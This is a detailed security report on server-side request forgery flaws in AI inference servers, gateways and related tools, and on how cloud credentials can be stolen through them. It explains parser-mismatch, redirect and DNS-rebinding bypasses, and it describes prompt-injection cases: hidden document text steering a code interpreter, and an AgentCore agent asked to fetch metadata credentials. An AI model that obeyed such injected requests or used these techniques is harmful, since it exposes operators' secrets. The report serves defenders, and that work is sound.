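VulnCheck corrected the rating on 23 July. *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* (2026), VulnCheck's official record, gives a score of 7.7. The vector now shows no impact on the LMDeploy server itself and a high impact on the confidentiality of other systems, which would include a metadata service. The first vector was most likely a mistake, so it is weak evidence that attackers cannot reach credentials. The corrected vector is equally weak evidence that they can, because a vector records someone's judgement of what could happen. The scores are also inconsistent. Under the older version 3.1 of the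 standard, the redirect flaw scores 8.6 and the original flaw 7.5, although the original was easier to use and gave access to the same places. The difference depends on whether the scorer counted harm to other systems separately.

The only test result OX quotes is the message the repaired code gave when it refused a redirect to 127.0.0.1, the test machine's own address. OX does not describe reading a credential. According to the record on the redirect flaw, internal content could be exposed "through the model pipeline", but that pipeline expects a picture, which is the same obstacle as before. The American cybersecurity agency CISA noted on 23 July that a proof of concept existed, a level below active exploitation in its scheme.

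### A disputed disclosure and an uncertain release

Chen reported the redirect flaw privately through GitHub on 12 June. After 36 days without an answer, he published it on 18 July. The developers merged a fix into the main code on 20 July. The fix stops `requests` from following redirects automatically and runs the check on every address in the redirect chain.

OX calls publication with a working demonstration worse than poor practice, and the developers' silence of more than 30 days "simply unacceptable". It says private reports usually stay private for 30 to 90 days, so Chen only just kept to the custom.

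GitHub's numbering suggests that the developers were already at work when Chen went public. Problem reports and proposed code changes share a single sequence, in which the fix is number 4734 and Chen's public report is 4761, so somebody had opened the proposed change first. The project takes about ten days to use 27 numbers, judging by its activity over the past year as recorded in ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The change may have started with another purpose, since vuln.today's *Lmdeploy*, a collection of vulnerability records, describes the fix as adding an allowlist of media hosts. But if it was a response to Chen's earlier report, a short reply to him might have kept the flaw private until the fix was ready.

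When OX wrote, no numbered release included the fix, so an operator had to use unreleased code or block the server's outgoing connections to internal addresses. Vulnerability databases differ on whether version 0.15.0 includes the fix. That version came out after the merge, and nine days later Snyk's *lmdeploy@0.15.0* still listed every version as vulnerable and the fix as unpublished. *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), an entry in Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, was updated in August and ends its list of affected versions at 0.14.0. OSV is more likely to be right, because Snyk's description closely follows VulnCheck's first advisory, which suggests that nobody had revised the entry. Version 0.18.0, now on PyPI, was released about ten weeks after the merge and almost certainly contains the fix. An operator who wants to be sure can repeat OX's test on a private installation.

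A second bypass of the check, CVE-2026-123818, became public in November 2026. According to vuln.today, the check and the downloader use different code to parse web addresses, so an attacker can write an address that the check parses as a public host and the downloader parses as an internal one. This works on versions 0.12.3 to 0.14.x and does not require the attacker to have a website. Both bypasses were possible because one piece of code approved an address while another decided where to connect. A network rule that blocks the connection itself would have stopped both.

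Updating to 0.18.0 fixes these vulnerabilities but leaves a worse one, CVE-2026-119706, which vuln.today listed at the end of October. It affects versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 and lets anyone who can reach one of the server's management functions run commands on the server without a password. An attacker who can run commands can get the credentials without using the image loader, even if IMDSv2 is in place.

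## vLLM: five flaws in checking media addresses

vLLM, which is far more widely used than LMDeploy, had the same mismatch between checking an address and connecting to it months earlier. Between October 2025 and April 2026 the project published four advisories about media addresses that could send the server into its own internal network. A fifth followed in August 2026. The advisories describe what an attacker could do and report no attacks on real servers.

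| Flaw | Advisory published | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity (CVSS) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | 7 October 2025 | 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 | 0.11.0 | 7.1 | No restriction on hosts |
| CVE-2026-24779 | 27 January 2026 | All before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | 7.1 | The check and the downloader parse an address differently |
| CVE-2026-25960 | 9 March 2026 | 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 | 0.17.0 | 5.4, 7.1 or 9.8, depending on the database | The January repair left the same mismatch in a second download method |
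| CVE-2026-34753 | 3 April 2026 | 0.16.0 to 0.18.1 | 0.19.0 | 5.4 | The batch runner had no check |
| CVE-2026-73560 | 17 August 2026 | All before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 | 6.5 | Download code for one model skipped the check |

### An allowlist that starts empty

vLLM normally downloads media through a component called `MediaConnector`. According to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), which reproduces the first advisory, the component accepted any web address in a user's request and sent a GET request to it, even if it led to another program on the same machine. The software company Red Hat logged the flaw on 18 June 2025 and set a deadline of 7 October, as Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6242 vllm* (2025) records. The advisory appeared on that day, so the developers had almost sixteen weeks to prepare a fix in private.

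The advisory focuses mainly on the risk to llm-d, a system that coordinates many copies of vLLM across a cluster. In its example, an attacker makes one copy call an internal management function and report false figures for its cache, so the cluster wrongly adds or removes machines. An attacker could also map the network by watching response times and error messages. The advisory does not mention cloud credentials. Of the first four advisories, only the one from April 2026 lists metadata services as a target.

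Version 0.11.0 added the allowlist option, `--allowed-media-domains`. The check rejects an address if the allowlist has entries and the host is not among them. The list is empty by default, so the server downloads from any host unless an operator sets the option. The code still worked this way in July 2026.

An operator who installed 0.11.0 without setting the option was therefore as exposed as before, but a vulnerability scanner that compares version numbers would report CVE-2025-6242 as fixed on that machine.

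The comparison also requires the exact host name, so an entry for a website does not cover a separate host that serves its images. It ignores the port, so an operator who lists an internal file server for its images also permits requests to every other web service on that host.

### One address with two hosts

The January and March 2026 flaws let attackers bypass the allowlist, so they affected only operators who had set one. Both flaws depend on an oddity in how programs parse web addresses.

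A web address can contain a username before the host, separated from it by an @ sign, as in `https://anna@one.example/`, where the host is `one.example`. A forward slash ends the host and begins the path to a page. Of the two main standards for web addresses, the older, RFC 3986, does not allow backslashes, while the WHATWG standard, which browsers follow, treats them like forward slashes. Parsing libraries also differ in how they handle backslashes.

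The host in the address `https://one.example\@two.example/` depends on how a parser treats the backslash. If the backslash ends the host, the host is `one.example` and the rest is the path to a page. If it is an ordinary character, everything before the @ is a username and the host is `two.example`. vLLM used three libraries that parse web addresses. The table gives the result for each, based on the comparison in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) and the account of the January flaw in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026).

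| Library | Use in vLLM | Host | The remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| `urlparse`, part of Python | The check, until the January repair | `two.example` | `one.example\` is a username |
| `urllib3` | Downloads by `load_from_url`, through the `requests` library; also the check since the January repair | `one.example` | `/%5C@two.example/` is the path, with the backslash encoded as `%5C` |
| `yarl` | Downloads by `load_from_url_async`, through the `aiohttp` library | `two.example` | `one.example\` is a username |

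Before the January fix, the check read the host as `two.example`, but `load_from_url` connected to `one.example`. An attacker who knew one permitted domain could put it after the @ sign and the real target before the backslash. The developers fixed this by using `urllib3` for the check as well, so that it parsed addresses the same way as `requests`.

This fixed only `load_from_url`. `load_from_url_async` does the same job but lets the server handle other requests during a download, so a busy online server would probably use it. It downloads through `aiohttp`, which relies on `yarl`. After the repair, the check identified the host as `one.example`, but the asynchronous download went to `two.example`. An attacker only had to swap the two names in the URL to bypass the check again.

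The repair may have created the second flaw. `urlparse` and `yarl` give the same host for this address, so the old check and the asynchronous download would have used the same host before the repair, if `yarl` parsed the address then as it did in March. OSV lists both download methods as affected by the January flaw, but its explanation covers only `requests`. The next table shows how each version handles the address under this interpretation.

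| vLLM version | Host in the check | `load_from_url` connects to | `load_from_url_async` connects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the January repair | `two.example` | `one.example` | `two.example` |
| After the January repair | `one.example` | `one.example` | `two.example` |
| 0.17.0 and later | `one.example` | `one.example` | `one.example` |

The databases disagree on which version first contained the January repair. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) gives 0.14.1, while NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail* gives 0.15.1 and lists only versions from 0.15.1 on as affected by the March flaw. A server running a version between these two has one of the flaws whichever database is right, although the lists of affected versions omit it. The safest course for operators is to treat every version before 0.17.0 as vulnerable.

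### Connecting to the address that passed the check

The March repair changed very little code. After the January repair, vLLM parsed the address and checked its host, but then passed the original text to the downloader, which parsed it again. The downloader now receives an address rebuilt from the first parse. In the rebuilt address, the backslash is encoded as `%5C` and comes after a forward slash, so `yarl` also takes `one.example` as the host.

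The principle is to parse an address once and then connect to exactly what passed the check. If the program passes on the original text instead, its safety depends on two libraries parsing every malformed address the same way, even after updates. Replacing one library with another, as the developers did in January, only changes which addresses the two parse differently.

vLLM does not follow the principle to the letter, because `yarl` still parses the rebuilt address. That is much safer than before, since the rebuilt text is in a standard form with little room for interpretation. A stricter program would look up the host's IP address, check that, and connect to it directly, which would also defeat DNS rebinding, a trick in which a name leads somewhere else on the second lookup. For a server with an allowlist this matters less, because the attacker would need control over a permitted name.

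LMDeploy's parsing flaw became public in November 2026, ten months after vLLM's January advisory explained the same mistake. Developers of similar inference servers evidently do not always study each other's advisories.

### Download code outside the check

`vllm run-batch` processes a file with one request on each line. From version 0.16.0, a request could link to an audio recording to be transcribed or translated, using the `file_url` field. The function that fetched the recordings did not use `MediaConnector`. OSV's *GHSA-pf3h-qjgv-vcpr* (2026) shows that it used the start of the address to tell a web link from inline data, then downloaded the link without checking the host or any redirect, even if an allowlist was set.

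The attacker needs some influence over the batch file. An outsider can't get this if a company's own staff write the file, but can easily if, for example, a call centre transcribes recordings overnight from links its clients submit. When a download failed, the function raised an error containing the HTTP status code. If the call centre passed such errors back, a client could tell whether an internal page exists. Version 0.17.0, which fixed the March flaw, did not fix this one. Version 0.19.0 did, and vLLM's allowlist now covers the batch runner too.

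The fifth flaw was in code for a single model family, MiMo-V2-Omni, which accepts images and audio. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), the code that prepares the model's input itself downloaded links and opened files on the machine's disk, ignoring both the allowlist and the separate limit on local files. OSV lists every version before 0.26.0 as affected, but only a server running such a model would use this code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes it as the same class of bug as the earlier ones, in code that their patches missed. As of October 2026, GitLab's list contained no later SSRF flaw.

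These two cases show that an address check inside the application protects only the downloads that pass through it. vLLM supports many models, and some come with their own code for preparing images and sound. Operators cannot tell from the settings whether a new model's code applies the allowlist. Egress control would limit these downloads too, because it applies to connections regardless of which function opens them.

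### What an attacker would get back

LMDeploy's published code does not make clear what a user sees when an image link leads to a text document, such as a set of credentials. vLLM's code is clearer. Its image loader passes the downloaded data to Pillow, and if Pillow cannot decode it, the user sees "Failed to load image" followed by Pillow's message. Pillow's standard message identifies the object in memory that held the data but does not quote the data.

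There is good evidence that users received these messages. GitLab's list includes a flaw in which Pillow's errors revealed memory addresses to clients, and vLLM's developers later added a function that removes the addresses. An attacker who pointed the image loader at a metadata service would therefore have learned that something had answered, but would not have received the credentials. This makes vLLM's image links a blind SSRF against the metadata service, although an attacker could have used them to read real pictures on an internal server, as with LMDeploy.

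The severity scores reflect this poorly. For the March flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) gives 7.1, while OSV's entry from the Python packaging database gives 5.4. The vectors differ only in how much the attacker can read, "high" in one and "low" in the other. Intruder, a security company with its own vulnerability tracker, shows 9.8 as the primary score. A score of 9.8 means that the attacker needs no account and can read, change and disable everything. The first part is right for a server without an access key, but the advisory doesn't support the second, because the flaw only makes the server send a GET request to an address the attacker chooses. For credential theft, 5.4 is more accurate, although an internal archive of scanned documents would justify the "high" rating for reading.

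A link to a public website can do more harm than one to an internal address. One of the 2026 advisories on GitLab's list describes a way to run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack, which worked against a default installation, used one of Pillow's error messages to learn where data was in memory, then exploited a flaw in a video decoder. IMDSv2 does not protect against code execution, so it would not have kept the credentials from this attacker. An allowlist would have blocked the link, but it does not check media sent inline as Base64 text, so operators still needed the update.

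### Open media addresses or safe defaults

Programs written for OpenAI's format may send vLLM links to images anywhere on the web. If the allowlist blocked every site until an operator added some, the first request with an image link would fail on a new installation. This would inconvenience someone testing a model on a laptop for no benefit, since a laptop has no metadata service.

Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting vllm package*, which covers the first flaw, suggests that the list of allowed domains could start empty, "forcing administrators to explicitly enable external media fetching". The developers added the list, but when it is empty, vLLM fetches media from any domain. Other vLLM defaults are stricter. `MediaConnector` refuses to open local files unless the operator has named a directory, and vLLM loads no tool servers or endpoint plugins until the operator asks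 for them.

Other projects have different defaults. Dynamo, the NVIDIA serving system that can run vLLM underneath, rejects all media requests unless the operator starts it with `--enable-multimodal`. Since version 0.12.3, LMDeploy has accepted links to any public address and refused links to internal ones. LMDeploy's rule seems the best default for vLLM too, because it leaves ordinary image links working and protects people who never read the security guide. Companies that keep their images on an internal server would need a setting to allow it. The rule is harder to implement correctly than a hostname allowlist, as LMDeploy's redirect flaw showed, so operators who can list the permitted hosts should still do so.

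Some operators, such as the furniture retailer, cannot list the allowed hosts in advance because their customers may have photographs on any site. The retailer could ask customers to upload their photographs, then store them in its own bucket and pass vLLM links to that bucket, so that it has to allow only one host. If the retailer's website instead downloads the photographs from customers' links, the SSRF risk moves to the website, which is an improvement only if the website's machine has a less valuable role.

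vLLM checks the first address and then lets the download library follow redirects, unless the operator sets `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`. An attacker who can get a permitted host to issue a redirect can therefore reach addresses outside the allowlist, much as with LMDeploy. vLLM recommends considering the setting, and an operator with an allowlist has little reason not to use it, although some legitimate links will stop working. The guide's example allowlist includes github.com, which normally redirects requests for image files to another host, so an operator who turned redirects off would have to list that host too.

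The first advisory rejects leaving the problem entirely to the orchestrator, the software that runs the servers in a cluster and can filter their traffic. According to the advisory, an orchestrator such as llm-d cannot easily tell the requests that vLLM makes for its own purposes from those a malicious user has caused, so the filtering rules become complicated and have to be maintained.

The argument is strong for ordinary internal traffic, because copies of vLLM in a cluster need to exchange data with each other. It can hold even for the metadata service. If a server gets its role's credentials there to load a model from storage, legitimate and malicious requests both go from the same machine to the same address. Only vLLM can identify which addresses came from a user.

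But the argument supports a check inside vLLM, whereas an optional check leaves the task to the operator, who is no better placed to do it than the orchestrator. The later flaws also weaken the argument, because the application can distinguish users' addresses from its own only if its code is correct, and in 2026 that code failed in four different places. A network rule is less precise, but an oddly placed backslash in an address does not affect it.

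### Paths that the access key leaves open

An access key limits who can submit a media address to vLLM. An older version of vLLM's security guide says that the key protected only paths beginning with `/v1`. The current version adds `/v2` and `/inference`. It lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected but later describes that path as a way around the key. The later passage is probably left over from the older version, where it was correct, but a cautious operator would test the path.

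Several paths remain open to anyone who can reach the server:

- `/invocations`, the SageMaker-compatible path, which accepts media addresses too.
- `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank` and `/generative_scoring`, which run the model for other purposes.
- `/pause`, `/abort_requests` and `/update_weights`, which control the server. A stranger could use the last of these to change how the model behaves.
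- `/tokenize`, which converts input into the units a model processes, along with several paths that report the server's status.

The `/tokenize` path handles media as well. One advisory on GitLab's list describes an attack through this path on servers running certain Qwen vision models, in which 74 extra bytes in a request raised the server's memory use from about 2.4 to 14.3 gigabytes. The attack needed no key. Because it used video settings, the path probably accepts media addresses too. GitLab also lists a flaw that let callers use the protected paths without the key.

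vLLM's developers advise operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend a reverse proxy in front of the server that forwards only the paths the application needs and blocks the rest. For the furniture retailer that would be a single path, `/v1/chat/completions`. The proxy would not stop a customer from submitting a bad link on that path, so the retailer would still need the allowlist.

### Metadata services in vLLM's security guide

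The guide warns about the metadata service twice, once for media addresses and once for the code interpreter. The code interpreter is a demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the model in a Docker container. An operator can enable it with `--tool-server demo`. By default the container inherits the machine's network configuration and may be able to reach 169.254.169.254. An attacker who can influence the model's input, for instance through text hidden in a document, may be able to influence the code the model writes.

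This path is more dangerous than an image link because Python code can send a PUT request, read the token and print the credentials as text. IMDSv2's token requirement would not stop it, but the hop limit of 1 normally would, unless the operator started the container on the machine's network, an option the guide mentions.

The guide recommends vLLM's own options, firewalls and stricter isolation for the tool. It does not discuss requiring IMDSv2 or narrowing the permissions of the machine's role, which are cloud account settings that would limit the damage when an option is missing or a check fails.

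Operators who avoid the metadata service by putting cloud keys into environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, can spread the keys further in vLLM. When vLLM runs across several machines with Ray, a framework for distributed computing, the current version copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to workers on the other machines. Another process running there under the same user account may be able to read them. Operators can list variables to hold back in a file that the guide describes, and its example includes `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `AWS_SESSION_TOKEN`.

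## MLflow, Ollama, LocalAI and LiteLLM: other server-side requests in the serving stack

An attacker who pointed LMDeploy or vLLM at a metadata service would probably have received only an error message. MLflow, which often runs beside inference servers, had a function that contacted a user-supplied address and returned the reply as text. A security company reported attempts to steal cloud credentials through it within hours of the flaw's publication in August 2026. Other programs used with models also contact addresses that users supply, including Ollama and LocalAI, which download models; LiteLLM, which forwards requests to AI providers; and Chainlit, which runs chat websites.

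### The webhook test in MLflow

An MLflow server records the settings and results of training runs and registers the finished models. If the model files are in cloud storage, the server's role usually has access to them. If the furniture retailer's team tracked its sofa model in MLflow, anyone who obtained that role's credentials could copy the model and any training photographs saved with it, and could perhaps replace the model that customers use. The retailer's allowlist for vLLM would not help, because the attack does not involve vLLM.

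By default, an MLflow server does not require a login. If the operator has turned on MLflow's built-in login, the attack requires valid credentials, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026). But the login came with a default password, so turning it on gave little protection unless the operator also changed the password. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) lists 3.16.1 as the version that fixed this flaw, roughly a year after a researcher reported it.

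The flaw was in MLflow's webhooks. A webhook is an address that a program notifies when something happens. For example, a user might register the address of a testing system so that MLflow sends it a message whenever a colleague adds a new model. To let users check the setup, MLflow has a test function that immediately sends a sample message and shows the status code and text of the reply.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), versions before 3.9.0 sent these messages to any address without checking it. Version 3.10.0 introduced a check, described in MLflow's advisory, which Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849* reproduces. By default the check accepted only `https://` addresses. It also looked up the host's IP addresses and refused any that were not on the public internet, so a URL pointing directly to the metadata service failed both tests.

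After the check, however, MLflow followed redirects without testing where they led, as LMDeploy did. An attacker could register a webhook on their own website, run the test and have the website redirect MLflow to the metadata service. MLflow sends webhook messages with POST, but after the most common type of redirect it requests the new address with a plain GET, which IMDSv1 answers. The test function then showed the attacker the response, so anyone with a website could use the flaw, CVE-2026-64849, as a readable SSRF against an MLflow server without a login.

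Two other types of redirect keep the POST method and the request body. An attacker could use them to send commands to internal services, such as one to stop a container, but could not get past IMDSv2, which requires a PUT request.

The researcher who reported the flaw tested it on MLflow 3.13.0. Having no cloud machine, the researcher put a made-up secret on a local web server, and MLflow returned it in full. This showed that an attacker could read the reply, which LMDeploy's published demonstration did not show. A credentials document is also text, so MLflow would very likely have returned one from a machine that accepts IMDSv1.

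### DNS rebinding

The advisory describes a second way past the check, DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates host names into IP addresses. Whoever owns a domain controls the answers for its names, can change them at any time, and can ask other computers to forget an answer after a few seconds. The attack takes advantage of a program that looks up the same name twice:

1. The attacker registers a webhook whose host name belongs to a domain they own.
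2. MLflow's check looks up the name. The attacker's DNS server answers with a public IP address, and the check approves it.
3. MLflow keeps the name but does not pass the approved IP address on to the code that makes the connection.
4. That code looks up the name again. This time the attacker's DNS server answers with an internal address, such as that of the metadata service.
5. MLflow connects to the internal address, which it has never checked.

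With MLflow's default settings, rebinding alone would probably not have exposed cloud credentials. Webhook addresses had to start with `https://`, so MLflow would have tried to open an encrypted connection, but the metadata service accepts only plain HTTP. A redirect avoids this problem because it can point to an `http://` address, and the advisory calls it the reliable method.

Rebinding is a greater danger in programs that accept `http://` links from users, as inference servers often do. LMDeploy's check, for example, looks up the IP address before the download starts, so an attacker could use rebinding to defeat it unless the download uses the same address.

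The usual remedy is to look up the name once, check the IP address, and connect to exactly that address. This takes extra work because download libraries normally do their own lookup and still need the name to verify the website's certificate.

Since version 3.15.0, MLflow has used a variant of this remedy. It opens the connection, then checks the IP address at the other end before sending anything. Each redirect opens a new connection through the same code, so the check covers both redirects and DNS rebinding. MLflow no longer sends requests to internal addresses, but an attacker may still be able to tell from the timing or the error whether a port is open.

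At first, the new check wrongly treated some IPv6 addresses as public. Some IPv6 addresses contain an IPv4 address so that machines on IPv6 networks can reach machines on IPv4 networks, and MLflow accepted some of these without examining the address inside. Four separate reports described ways to exploit this. Version 3.16.0 extracts the inner address before checking whether it is public, and the advisory recommends this version to anyone whose network translates between IPv6 and IPv4.

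Another SSRF flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in appeared in October. Pentest-Tools.com's *MLflow <3.17.0* (2026) places it in a third-party scorer, a component that grades a model's answers. MLflow had fixed its webhooks, but operators needed version 3.17.0 to close this second route. vLLM's developers had a similar problem with their batch runner.

### Evidence of exploitation

The first researcher reported the flaw privately to MLflow on 12 June 2026. Two weeks later, another researcher who had found it independently described it in the project's public issue tracker. Attackers could therefore have read about it more than seven weeks before the official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), appeared on 17 August.

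The record named 3.15.0 as the fixed version, but on 19 August CERT-Renater, a French computer security team, circulated a copy of the advisory that still listed no patched version (*Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN851*, 2026). An administrator who relied on that copy might have concluded that there was no update to install.

watchTowr, a security company with a worldwide network of honeypots, reported the first attacks in a LinkedIn post, which Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, quotes. Within hours of the CVE being "assigned", watchTowr detected indiscriminate scanning for MLflow servers and recorded attempts against cloud-hosted ones. GitHub had reserved the number on 20 July, so watchTowr presumably means the publication on 17 August.

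CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August and gave American federal agencies until 2 September to act. According to the change history kept by OpenCVE (2026), a vulnerability tracker, a CISA assessment received that morning recorded no exploitation, but by the evening the entry listed exploitation as "active".

There is thus good evidence of attempts, but much less of successful theft. The catalogue entry, reproduced by stack.watch (2026), says that the flaw "can allow" attackers to reach metadata services, but does not mention stolen credentials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) reports the listing but adds no evidence.

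The claim of theft comes mainly from watchTowr, which wrote that attackers were "exfiltrating cloud credentials and secrets". Arghire reports this as fact in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. But in the quoted statement, watchTowr does not name a victim or say whether the credentials came from real servers or from honeypots, which can supply false ones. Real thefts are likely, though, because the attack is easy and many AWS machines still accept IMDSv1.

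Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* goes further, reporting that several organisations traced intrusions to their MLflow servers and that attackers used the stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency and create new accounts. It gives no names, dates or sources for these incidents. Intruders commonly do these things with stolen cloud credentials, so the description could be accurate, but someone could also have written it without knowing of any actual case.

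Rescana also says that honeypots recorded attempts against the metadata services of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. This is plausible because a scanner often doesn't know which cloud a server is in and can try all three. But the attempts on Google Cloud and Azure should have failed, because MLflow sets the request headers itself and a redirect cannot add the fixed header that each service requires. The flaw therefore threatens cloud credentials on AWS machines that have a role and still accept IMDSv1. On Google Cloud and Azure, an attacker could still read internal web pages and services that don't require a login.

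### Downloading a model from a chosen address

Some programs that serve models let the user choose where to download them from. Ollama normally downloads models from its own library, but its download function also accepts a web address in place of a model name. CVE-2026-5530 covers this behaviour in versions up to 0.18.1. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that the vendor has not released a patch.

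The SSRF is blind, because Ollama expects a description of a model and returns an error if it gets anything else. The error differs depending on whether the connection failed, timed out or produced an unreadable reply, so an attacker could use it to map an internal network. A more serious danger is that the attacker supplies a malicious model. Zenity Labs points to CVE-2024-37032, a 2024 vulnerability that allowed a model's description to make Ollama overwrite files on the machine. An attacker could then run code, and IMDSv2 does not protect against that.

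Most of the sessions in the largest figure for attacks on Ollama did not use SSRF. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, sending harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find servers with access to commercial models.

The SSRF campaign was much smaller, peaking over Christmas with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. Some of its requests targeted a text message service instead of Ollama. The campaign made servers contact websites that record visits, the same kind of test that was run against LMDeploy. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for rewards.

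Zenity Labs saw a few dozen similar requests from three addresses on its own honeypots in March and April 2026. It is more suspicious of the senders because other security services had flagged the addresses as malicious. But one address was an exit point of Tor, an anonymity network, and many users share such addresses, so its reputation is weak evidence about this sender. Even Zenity Labs calls the campaign reconnaissance. Neither company reports an attempt to reach a metadata service through Ollama.

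LocalAI is another program for running models on one's own machines. According to MITRE's *LocalAI* (2026), versions up to 4.3.1 let anyone who could reach the server use its model installation function, without logging in, to make it fetch an internal address. LocalAI then included part of the reply in its error message. George Chen, who also found LMDeploy's redirect flaw, reported this flaw (CVE-2026-59707). When the record appeared in July, CISA knew of a proof of concept but no attacks.

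How much an attacker could steal depends on where the error message cuts off the text. A role name is short and might well fit, but an attacker needs both keys and the session token from the credentials document, and the token is the longest of the three and comes after the keys. The same function had a similar flaw in 2024, CVE-2024-6095. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, notes that the length of the error message also limited the output in that case. LocalAI's developers fixed that flaw in version 2.17, but internal addresses were still reachable two years later.

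TorchServe, a server for models built with the PyTorch library, is an older example. In 2023 researchers at Oligo Security showed that its management interface accepted model files from any web address by default. Their main concern was code execution, because a model package can contain code that the server runs.

### Sending a provider's key to the attacker

Companies that use several commercial models often put a gateway between their programs and the providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, supports about 140 providers and stores the company's keys for them. It also lets a request specify the provider's address, which is useful for companies with their own model servers.

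TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes a flaw that Check Point Research, a security lab, found in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-59823). A user of the gateway could make it send a request, with the provider's key attached, to a server they controlled, then read the key from that server's log. Version 1.83.9 fixed the flaw.

Because the secret is in the outgoing request, the attacker doesn't need to see the reply. IMDSv2 and a narrow role don't protect the key, because the cloud provider did not issue it. A firewall rule that blocks only the metadata address doesn't help either, but an allowlist of the model providers' hosts would. The flaw has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for MLflow's. The lower score is reasonable because the attacker needs an account on the gateway, but a company whose employees or customers all have accounts should take the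 flaw more seriously. A thief can run up large bills with the key or sell it.

Attackers were already looking for a similar weakness. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to its LiteLLM honeypots between 7 April and 1 June 2026. Of these, 2,704 tried to make the gateway send out its master key, which controls the whole installation, by using a function that tests a provider's settings. LiteLLM had blocked user-supplied provider addresses in 2024, after CVE-2024-6587, but it checked only the top level of a request, and these requests put the address one level down.

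Zenity Labs repeated the attack on a real copy of LiteLLM and received the key. The attack worked if the operator had set no master key or had kept the example key from the documentation. Version 1.83.14 rejected it.

The count of 2,704 reflects one attacker's software more than how common such attacks are. All the requests gave the same browser name, and each source address typically sent exactly 159 of them on a single day.

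Another 16 requests, all from one IP address, used the route that LiteLLM had closed in 2024. Fourteen targeted the metadata service and two targeted the sender's own server. Zenity Labs regards this as a direct path to the machine's cloud identity, but the laboratory test it describes covers only the master key. The test shows that LiteLLM sends a model request as a POST and adds its own path to the target URL, so the metadata service would probably have returned an error.

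The problem returned in September 2026 with CVE-2026-84377, which let logged-in users override a provider's address and extract stored keys (SentinelOne, 2026). Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fix it, so an operator who had stopped updating at 1.83.9 was still exposed.

### Chat websites and document converters

Chainlit is a framework for building chatbots, and its server fetches some of the content that appears in a conversation. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft* (2026) reports two vulnerabilities that researchers at Zafran Security found. One of them, CVE-2026-22219, is an SSRF flaw that let an attacker make the server request internal addresses, including the metadata service, and store the replies. It affected only installations that stored their data using the SQLAlchemy database component. Chat websites normally let users open the content of their own conversations,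 so the attacker could probably read the replies after a short delay. On an AWS machine that accepts IMDSv1, the attacker could then have obtained the role's credentials.

The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-22218, let a logged-in user read any file that Chainlit could read, including the one listing its environment variables. An attacker could get cloud keys stored in those variables without any request to the metadata service. Chainlit fixed both flaws in version 2.9.4, released on 24 December 2025, a month after Zafran reported them.

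The same article describes a flaw in a server for Microsoft's MarkItDown, a tool that converts documents to text for AI models. The security company BlueRock found that the server would fetch any address a user or an AI agent gave it. A converter that produces text can handle a credentials document, unlike an image loader. BlueRock, too, describes credential theft on AWS machines with IMDSv1.

The table compares these flaws in the versions they affected.

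| Component | Source of the address | What the attacker sees of the reply | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, webhook test (CVE-2026-64849) | A webhook that the caller registers, followed by a redirect | All of it, as text | Role credentials on AWS machines with IMDSv1; text from internal services |
| Ollama, model download (CVE-2026-5530) | The model name in the request | Only different error messages | No credentials directly; the layout of the internal network |
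| LocalAI, model installation (CVE-2026-59707) | The address of a model description | Part of it, in an error message | Text from internal services; the name of the role, and its credentials only if the message is long enough |
| LiteLLM, provider address (CVE-2026-59823) | The address of the AI provider in the request | Not needed, as the key is in the outgoing request | Keys for AI providers |
| LiteLLM, connection test | The provider address in the settings being tested | Not needed, as the key is in the outgoing request | The gateway's master key |
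| Chainlit (CVE-2026-22219) | Content that a user adds to a conversation | Probably all of it, once the server has stored it | Role credentials on AWS machines with IMDSv1 |
| MarkItDown server | The document that a user or agent asks it to convert | All of it, as converted text | Role credentials on AWS machines with IMDSv1 |

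## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: credentials exposed through a prompt

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service that runs AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use and what input to give them. When AWS released it in late 2025, six years after introducing IMDSv2, the metadata service inside it still answered requests without a token. An attacker could therefore ask an agent, in ordinary language, to open the metadata address and repeat what it found there. Two security companies reported the problem to AWS within weeks of each other. Both also found that AWS's setup tool created roles that let one agent reach the code and memory of other agents in the same account.

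### A metadata service in every session

A company that uses AgentCore supplies the agent's code, and AWS runs it. Each conversation gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that exists only for that session, to keep users' data separate. AgentCore uses microVMs to run the agent's own code (the Runtime component), code the model writes (Code Interpreter) and a web browser the model operates (Browser).

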